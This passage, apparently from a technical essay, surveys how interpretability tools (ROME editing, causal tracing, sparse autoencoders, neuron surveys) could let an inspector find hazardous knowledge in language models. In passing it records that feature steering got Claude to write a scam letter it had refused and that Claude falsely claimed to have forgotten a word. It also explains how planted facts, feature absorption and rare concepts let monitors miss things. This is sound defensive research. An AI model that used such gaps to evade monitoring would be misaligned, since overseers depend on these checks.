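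### What an edit misses

Tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so GPT-2 XL processes the end of "Space Needle" before it reaches "is located in the city of", and the edited block adds the same Paris value whatever question follows. Every related answer that should change has to change as a result of that one addition, and many don't. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME works in one direction, so a model that places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when someone asks for a landmark in Seattle. The tower's country and time zone should change too, but in tests of such consequences, ROME and similar methods have often left the old answers unchanged.

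Repeated edits cause further damage, and the formula for r shows why. If r is typically 0.02, positive or negative, for unrelated subjects, one edit moves each of their outputs by 2% of the edit's size, which hardly matters. If the errors are independent, 1,000 edits move each output by about 0.02 × √1000, or 63% of the size of one edit. Models given a series of ROME edits do gradually lose earlier edits and later break down quite suddenly. Researchers developed MEMIT and AlphaEdit largely to delay this.

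The most demanding test is whether an edited model treats the new fact like its other knowledge. *Believe It or Not*, an October 2025 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, tested whether a model used an implanted fact to answer questions several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for ordinarily learned facts. Methods that edit selected weights failed to implant facts this deeply. Training on many artificial documents written as if the fact were true often worked, but less well when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

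This matters when measuring an inspection tool's detection rate by planting facts in a test model. A ROME edit would be quick to make but a poor substitute for ordinary learned facts, since a tool could find facts that sit in one layer under one name but miss many that the model learned from thousands of web pages. Artificial documents are a better way to plant the facts, though apparently not for every kind of fact.

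### The neurons behind a fact

Tracing narrows a fact down only to a region of the network, and several groups have tried to get down to individual neurons. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), the Google DeepMind researchers who followed Michael Jordan's name through Pythia, knew which layers turn an athlete's name into a sport. In *Fact Finding*, they tried to explain how the neurons in those layers do this, but did not succeed despite considerable effort. This may be partly because nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball. The model has to memorise the connection, so there may be no rule in the middle of the calculation for a researcher to discover.

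In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, interpret a neuron by its output, whereas earlier work had mostly described a neuron by the texts that activate it. They take the fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream and translate it into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding which words an internal state makes more likely. To find out which neurons a fact depends on, they switch neurons off and check whether the model still gets the fact right.

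The model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, however, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are "distributed" but "still readable". They describe recall as following several paths that a person can interpret, which fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that several independent mechanisms each push the model towards the right answer. It also fits Shone and Dunlap's other results, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once and that its output keeps much the same meaning from layer to layer.

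Switching off one neuron does so little because the model picks the word with the highest score, and each score is approximately a sum of many contributions. If "Seattle" leads the next candidate by 5 points and no neuron contributes more than 0.25 points to that lead, changing the answer requires switching off at least 20 neurons, and more if other components compensate for the loss.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Each neuron in this model has a gate that can block its output. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its fixed list. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so somebody searching a catalogue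 of such descriptions for "John" would have missed it.

Reading the neuron's output solves that problem, but the name it contributes belongs to two unrelated facts. An inspector who sees only "John" can't tell whether the model is recalling a hacking tool or an evangelist without also seeing what the other active neurons contribute. Switching this neuron off to suppress knowledge of the tool would probably also weaken the answer about the Gospel. "Related to the fact" is also a looser standard than "sufficient to reconstruct the fact", and an inspector who did not already know the answer would need something closer to the second.

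Reading a fact from neurons seems easier than removing it through them, because one path is enough to show that the fact is there, while removing it means dealing with all the paths. In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

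### The need to know the answer first

To use causal tracing, a researcher must already have a subject to corrupt, a prompt that expresses the relation, and the answer whose probability the method tracks. An inspector who has all three can ask the model the question directly. If the model answers correctly, this black-box test has already shown that it holds the fact. Tracing adds only a rough location, which is not a good guide to where an edit would work.

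Tracing could be more useful where the model refuses to answer, because activations at a name can contain associations that the output leaves out. The inspector still has to think of the name. Reading neurons requires less from the inspector, who can in principle run the model on a text about nerve agents and see which concepts appear without specifying an answer. But the inspector still has to start with a text on the right subject. All these experiments concern answers of a word or two, while a synthesis has quantities, conditions and an order of steps, which do not fit into a subject, a relation and an object.

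The number of facts is another obstacle. If GPT-2 XL can store 2 bits per parameter and a fact takes 100 bits, the model could hold about 30 million facts. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements, or about 0.003% of that total. Computers could trace many more, but someone would first have to list the statements to trace.

An inspector can begin from the weights in one case, when someone has edited the model with ROME. ROME adds multiples of the same row to every row of a matrix, which can make the rows more alike. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify which layer was edited, and shows that the altered weights can also indicate which relation the edit concerned, such as location. This would help against a person who uses ROME to plant a false statement in an open model and then passes the file on. A fact learned in ordinary training has no such mark,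 because training adjusts all the layers together, repeatedly.

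## Surveys of a whole model with sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations produces a long list of features without anyone having to name a concept first, whereas tracing and editing start from a fact that somebody already knows. If the list covered most of what the model represents, an inspector could search it for concepts such as weapons or racism. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made lists with millions of features, and researchers have since tested how complete and trustworthy these lists are.

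### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a two-layer network that researchers train on activations from a language model, usually from one place in one layer. The first layer, the encoder, turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths. The second, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results up, and the total should come out close to x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In slightly simplified notation, the strength of feature i is

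fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and the reconstruction is

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and offset for the feature, dᵢ is the feature's direction, c is a constant list of numbers, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature strength, so that most features are zero on most tokens.

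Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, and the SAE has a "bridges" feature with direction (1, 0), a "San Francisco" feature with direction (0, 1) and a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature with direction (0.8, 0.6). The model reads a text and produces the activations (4, 3). The SAE could explain them as 4 units of "bridges" plus 3 of "San Francisco", or as 5 units of "Golden Gate Bridge". Both reconstructions are perfect, but with λ = 0.1 the first costs 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favours the second. An encoder that produces it could calculate:

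- bridges: 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, which becomes 0
- San Francisco: −2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = −5, which becomes 0
- Golden Gate Bridge: 3 × 4 + 3 × 3 − 16 = 5

With the activations (5, 0), the same encoder gives 5 for "bridges" and 0 for the other two.

A strength of 4.95 would give a slightly lower loss than 5, because the reduction in the sparsity penalty outweighs the small error. SAEs of this kind therefore systematically underestimate the strength of their features, and Templeton and colleagues believe that this does significant harm. A less obvious problem is that only the sparsity penalty distinguished the two explanations, so the SAE would use one feature even if the language model really used "bridges" and "San Francisco" separately.

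### How the features get their names

Training gives each feature a direction but no label, so researchers run the SAE over a large body of text, collect passages that activate the feature, and have another language model describe what they have in common. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a standard way of checking the label. The labelling model is given new passages, some of which activate the feature, and uses the label to estimate how strongly each one does. The score is the rank correlation between the estimated and actual activations. Smith and colleagues warn that a plain average of these scores can mislead, because a vague feature that is active on a tenth of all tokens matters much more than one that is rarely active. They recommend weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

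Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activating passages per feature, for a few features with simple meanings, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages with strong activations fitted the label well. Weaker activations were less specific, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

These ratings measure how often the concept is present when the feature is active. An inspector also needs to know how often the feature is inactive when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. A feature labelled "nerve agents" could be active only on texts about nerve agents and still be inactive on half of them.

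### The large surveys

Anthropic first showed in 2023 that SAEs could find interpretable features in a one-layer language model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported on three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for famous people, countries, neighbourhoods and bugs in computer code. Some features were very general. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to photographs of the bridge even though the SAE was trained only on text.

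Some of the features Templeton and colleagues found concerned harmful material, including biological weapons, scam emails, racist slurs, gender bias in occupations, manipulation, secrecy, and people who hide their strength until they can turn on someone. Steering with these features changed the model's behaviour. With the scam feature set to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a fraudulent request for a million dollars, which it had previously refused to do. With a feature for awareness of gender bias set to five times its maximum, it completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" with "she" or "her" and explained that nursing had historically been a female profession.

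Templeton and colleagues advise against reading much into the existence of such features. The model was trained on many stories about betrayal and many articles about biological weapons, so it would be surprising if it had no features for them. The passages that most activated the weapons feature discuss, among other things, how hard biological agents are to detect. Finding this feature shows that the model represents the subject, as almost any model trained on the web does, but not whether it could give someone a working procedure.

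In June 2024, OpenAI reported an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features, trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, a design called TopK, instead of penalizing feature strength. Both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are closed models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the surveys. They can survey two of Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs that the company published in August 2024 and that covers every layer of both models. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can type in a sentence and see which features it activates. Smith and colleagues remark that the features an arbitrary sentence activates often don't have a clear explanation.

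### What the surveys leave out

Templeton and colleagues found that many features in their larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves about 12 million working features in the largest dictionary, out of 34 million. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet seems to include the dead ones.

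The live features don't account for all of the activations either. The three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token on average. If 35% remains unexplained, the typical error is about 59% (the square root of 0.35) as large as the activations' typical distance from their mean. This error could be noise, but it could also contain concepts for which the SAE has no feature. When OpenAI made GPT-4 continue from an SAE's reconstruction of its activations instead of the real ones, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

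Templeton and colleagues tested coverage more directly with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many of them. The researchers gave the model a prompt about each borough, had Claude label the five most active features at the last token, and asked a person whether any label was specific to that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, a less complete list than the model gave when asked.

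A borough without its own feature may still be represented by several features together. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. But an inspector who searched the labels for "New York City" would miss this combination, and features that all look harmless could together describe a dangerous substance in the same way.

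Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found much the same pattern in all four. A dictionary with N live features is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept that appears at least once in roughly every N tokens. With 12 million live features, this is about one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, and the amount of text needed to train the SAE probably grows in proportion.

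This is a problem for an inspector, because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are presumably much rarer in ordinary text than the names of fruits. Training an SAE on text about a single subject might help, but only if what matters is how often a concept appears in the SAE's own training text, rather than in the language model's. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which matters, because the two sets of text were very similar. Someone would also have to choose the subject in advance.

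Experiments with artificial data show a similar bias towards common concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time to produce activations. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

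The test may be harder than finding features in a real model, because its features interfere more. By the formula given earlier, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce an error of √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.16 in the example of a model with 4,096 numbers per token. Even with this crowding, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, while another type of SAE, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 out of 3,200. BatchTopK still explained about two thirds of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs activations fairly well may have found hardly any of the right features.

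Larger dictionaries also divide some concepts from smaller dictionaries into more specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. The "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven more specific features in the largest. Other features, such as a group about earthquakes, have no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. The number of features therefore doesn't measure how much a model knows, since it depends partly on how finely the SAE divides the same material.

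Feature absorption causes more trouble for an inspector, because it makes a feature fail to activate on some texts that should activate it. For example, a model might represent "nerve agents" and "sarin" as two directions at right angles, and a text about sarin might activate both at strength 1. With two separate features, the sparsity penalty would be 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the activations just as well at a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The SAE can then learn a "sarin" feature that includes the general concept, and a "nerve agents" feature that responds to every nerve agent except sarin. Someone who monitors only the general feature would miss a user's question about sarin, and the feature's label would not reveal the exception.

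Newer designs reduce this problem. Smith and colleagues say that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, have made substantial progress on absorption. These SAEs were also among the three types that recovered less than a tenth of the true features in the artificial test, though they did somewhat better than the others on moderately common features.

All of this concerns one layer. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them all with current methods would take far more computing power than training the model did.

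### Controls with random networks

A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels by marking tokens in a passage and asking a language model whether the marked tokens fit the label.

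For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same. The test itself worked, since scores were close to guessing in another control, where the researchers replaced each token's starting numbers with fresh noise every time that token appeared. In the smallest model, the trained version scored higher than the random ones. An earlier comparison with a one-layer model also found a clear difference, so the problem may get worse as models grow.

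This is probably because words already have much of the structure that SAEs look for. Any particular word is absent from most texts, and a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "London" in a network that has learned nothing about London. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The researchers stress that SAEs may well find things in trained models that are not in random ones.

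A feature that responds to the word "sarin" therefore shows an inspector only that the word is in the text. Translation is a better test. A random network cannot connect the English name of the Golden Gate Bridge with its Chinese name or a photograph of it, so a feature that responds to all three must reflect something the model has learned. The examples that Templeton and colleagues chose pass this test, but they are only a few of the millions of features.

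Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE rather than the language model. They fixed either the feature directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they let the directions change but kept their overlap with their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether features can be used to edit specific facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Their reconstructions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%.

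The features in the third version could still learn a good deal, despite their random starting points. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can reach an overlap of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in the main model tested overlap by only about 0.02. Still, if an SAE with such restrictions does about as well as an ordinary one on the standard tests, a good score on them does not show that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

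*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making this kind of control routine. The title refers to an experiment from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of spots at once. The paper's remedy for interpretability is to apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and to calculate

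p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applied this test to probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative in BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have concluded that BERT had learned something that was largely available from the words themselves.

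### Google DeepMind's comparison with plain probes

Scaling up SAEs was once one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, along with basic research on how they work. In 2025, Smith and colleagues on that team tested whether SAEs helped with a task that people cared about for other reasons, which was detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak disguised it and the model complied.

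The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. To make the task harder, they also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and so should cope better with new jailbreaks.

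Instead, a plain probe on the residual stream did better, scoring above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could separate those, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

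Part of the reason is that the SAE loses relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score on the new prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE they had trained further on chats. On prompts similar to the training set, the drop was only about 0.002, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed it. They think harmful intent may also be too complicated for a few features to capture, in which case even a perfect SAE might have failed.

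Other comparisons were slightly more favorable to SAEs. Anthropic researchers found that SAEs had a small advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Templeton and colleagues had built simple probes from the same few examples that they used to find features, but could not interpret any of the probes or, in most cases, use them to steer the model. SAEs may therefore be useful when only a few examples are available. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared methods on many datasets and found that SAEs occasionally performed best on one, but that adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve the results.

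Smith and colleagues decided to make SAE research a lower priority because of their own result and similar results from other groups. They planned instead to compare versions of a model before and after further training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. They also suggested that their field had invested too much in SAEs. They did not abandon SAEs, and Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

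### Discovering what nobody thought to look for

The researchers chose the concept of harmful intent in advance and had thousands of labelled examples of it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all come from tasks of this kind, and that SAEs can be powerful tools for finding unknown concepts even if they are worse at detecting known ones. This would matter a great deal to an inspector, who can train a probe for nerve agents but not for a danger that nobody has thought of.

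There is some evidence for this, including from Google DeepMind's own experiment. When Smith and colleagues looked for the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison and doubt they would have noticed it using only probes. The correction also helped the plain probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks too.

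However, the SAE had found a flaw in the researchers' data, not something harmful in the model. Kantamneni and Engels also used SAEs to find flaws in datasets, then found the same flaws by simpler methods. One was to read the passages in a large collection of text that most strongly activated a plain probe. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same research, they say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

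Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. It claimed to have done so, although it cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. The researchers found, unexpectedly, that a feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When they set the feature to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget it. They learned something new about what goes on inside the model, but they had chosen the prompt because they already knew that it produced a false answer.

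Kantamneni and Engels mention two earlier studies that come closer to what an inspector would want. In one, researchers used SAE features to find and remove bias in classifiers. In the other, they used them to find undesirable features in a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. Each study examined a single case in detail, and Kantamneni and Engels note that studies of this kind vary in how rigorously they compare SAEs with other methods. Auditing games offer a better test, because the investigator does not know what is hidden in the model but somebody else does.

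*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical test because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. An SAE could suggest many useful hypotheses even if most of its features were unreliable, as long as someone checks each hypothesis in another way. Smith and colleagues could make this check for the question marks by reading the prompts.

The bias towards common concepts is harder to overcome. A danger that nobody has thought of is likely to be rare in ordinary text, and rare concepts are the least likely to have their own feature. Even if the danger has one, the feature stays inactive until some text activates it, and a million ordinary web pages might never mention the particular pathogen a user later asks about.

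## Surveys of a model's own neurons

Researchers can survey a language model's neurons without training a second network to find them. Each feed-forward block has a known number of neurons, and everything the block adds to the residual stream comes from them. A survey of neurons would therefore leave no unexplained remainder in these blocks, unlike a sparse autoencoder, but it would not cover attention. For several years, few researchers tried this because most neurons seemed impossible to label. In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

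### Why researchers left neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported one in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater in that study scored neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable.

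Two other observations counted against inspecting individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap mention that the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, so a label that was right for one layer might be wrong for the next. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which unrelated concepts can share a neuron. An inspector who identified one of a neuron's concepts therefore could not infer the others from it.

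However, Bricken and colleagues also showed that a neuron can mix concepts without superposition. Imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own word. The model's loss is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gives to the right word. If the neuron is on for the first kind of text only, the model can give the right word a probability of 1 for that kind but only 1/3 for each of the others, so its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two kinds, the probability is 1/2 for all four, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, whether or not the two kinds of text are related. So even if superposition is rare, neurons might still be hard to interpret.

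### How a gated neuron works

Most of the recent work concerns gated neurons, which have three sets of weights. For a residual stream x, the neuron calculates

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds this activation times a fixed list of numbers, d, to the residual stream. The first factor is the gate. SiLU(z) stands for z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z if z is large and positive, close to zero if z is large and negative, and never below about −0.28.

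If g·x is 3 and u·x is 2, the gate is open and the activation is about 5.7. If u·x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. If g·x is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only about −0.28 when u·x is 2 and 0.28 when u·x is −2.

A basic neuron, which turns negative numbers into zero, can only add its list or add nothing, while a gated neuron can also subtract it. Strong positive and strong negative activations come from different texts and have opposite effects on the model's answer, so researchers label the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles. Someone who looked at only one pole, or at both together, could easily conclude that the neuron made no sense. The "John" neuron described earlier, for example, adds the name only when its activation is negative.

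### Cammarata's estimate and recursive generalization

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata found a single main job for an estimated 90% of neuron poles, though many also have related minor uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata also reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

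These percentages count poles, and each neuron has two. If a neuron's poles were independent, 90% of poles would correspond to 81% of neurons with one main job at each end. The small remainder of 2–4% is still between 65,000 and 130,000 poles in Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons. The change from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because the two figures come from different models and different ways of judging a neuron.

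Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on a single score. One difficulty is deciding how weak an activation to include. One neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one job, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. The tools also make mistakes. An automatic tool gave the *Titanic* neuron some unrelated jobs because it used only the words before each activation, and it missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. About 97% of the neurons in the sets Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and the figure covers only strong activations.

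Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new meanings during training that are close to one it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron's meanings were unrelated, although each step is easy to follow. If this explanation is right, an inspector who found one meaning would have some idea where to look for the others, which would not be the case under superposition.

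Much of the evidence against superposition comes from the image models that made the idea popular. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, reports that the older tools were misleading. To find out what a neuron detected, researchers had a program generate the picture that activated it most. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these pictures whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the activations that real photographs produce and looked at what suppressed the neuron. They found that the cat-and-car neuron responded to V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of flame, and that round shapes suppressed it.

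The other standard example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata helped publish it in 2020 as evidence of superposition, but now argues that if the network were storing the car there, a later part of the network would have to read out the combination, and none does. 高 reports that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly faces the camera. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

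Labels like "V shape" are broad, and it is easy to find something that any two pictures have in common. The fox and the flames support the new label because they are different objects that both fit it. Superposition also seems to make the wrong prediction in one experiment. Cammarata shrank a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Signals could not bypass this layer, so under superposition the remaining neurons should have responded to unrelated things. Cammarata reports that all ten were instead readable and covered broader categories. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

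This is decent evidence about curves, but it may not apply to language. Elhage and colleagues found that features in their toy networks overlapped only when most were usually absent, and a particular nerve agent is much rarer in text than a curve is in photographs.

Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about neurons from theory in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, while still expecting something like superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that if both were compressed, interference would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved. The residual stream also needs compression more. In GPT-2 XL, 48 blocks of 6,400 neurons each must all communicate through the same 1,600 numbers per token. Linsefors adds that when Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's weights into simple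 pieces, the feed-forward blocks needed fewer pieces than they had neurons. The argument applies only to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need to compress. If the argument is right, neurons are a better place to look than the residual stream, where the sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained.

### Testing the neurons of one model

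Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested the claim about neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks called experts. A router picks a few of these for each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token.

In every layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. Tigges and colleagues began by keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero, while leaving the shared expert unchanged. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, so on ordinary text the model depends mostly on strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe best.

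An inspector still can't ignore 92.2% of the neurons, because a different set is weak on every token. The average loss can also hide large errors on a few tokens. If the loss is normally 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. If that whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the average would be the same, but the right word would become about 300 times less likely at those tokens. Some of them could be part of a rare fact about chemistry.

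Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped its activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Rare modes may have little effect on an average, but someone searching for an unusual piece of knowledge would want to find them. The researchers judged neurons mainly by their role in the computation and treated similarity between texts as secondary, so a mode is not the same as a topic.

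AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a language model judged from the description whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because a description can pass it while being too broad. If the description were "toxic organophosphates" and the neuron responded only to pesticides, the judge would still tell its passages from random ones, but an inspector would be wrong to conclude that the neuron detects nerve agents, which belong to the same chemical family. High accuracy also means less when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it is active and when it isn't, the judge will probably pick out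 the right passage along with about 50 wrong ones.

A harder test measured how well a description could replace a neuron's real activations. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers had a model guess the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, then used these guesses in place of the real activations. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute could repair. For example, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 100 units and the best possible substitute could remove 80 of them, the guesses would remove about 58. This is better evidence than the detection score because the description has to predict how strong each activation is, and the result depends on how the guesses affect the model's predictions. However, it applies only where the neuron is strongly active, and even there about a quarter of the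 repairable damage remains.

The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such a text confirms that a neuron's description captures something the neuron responds to, but the description may still be incomplete. This may still be the most useful result for an inspector, because most tools require someone to choose a text first, while this search starts from a neuron and produces the text. An inspector could in principle repeat the search for every neuron and see whether any of them leads to a subject that nobody had thought to test.

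### What neurons contribute

Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron by what it contributes, not by the texts that activate it, and they tested the old objections on that basis. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron contributes only one concept, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts at different times, for example through its other pole, without counting toward the 1%.

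They tested the objection about layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. An inspector can therefore use one method of translation for nearly the whole model, and can more easily add up what neurons in different layers contribute to the same answer. Their third finding is that facts depend on many neurons but remain readable.

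Readable neurons have some practical use. In Shone and Dunlap's second post, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked out neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples, using the passages that activate the neurons, their descriptions and the words they promote. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders similarly did worse than plain probes. Steering a model with the neurons' outputs worked about as well as using trained methods.

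### More neurons in larger models

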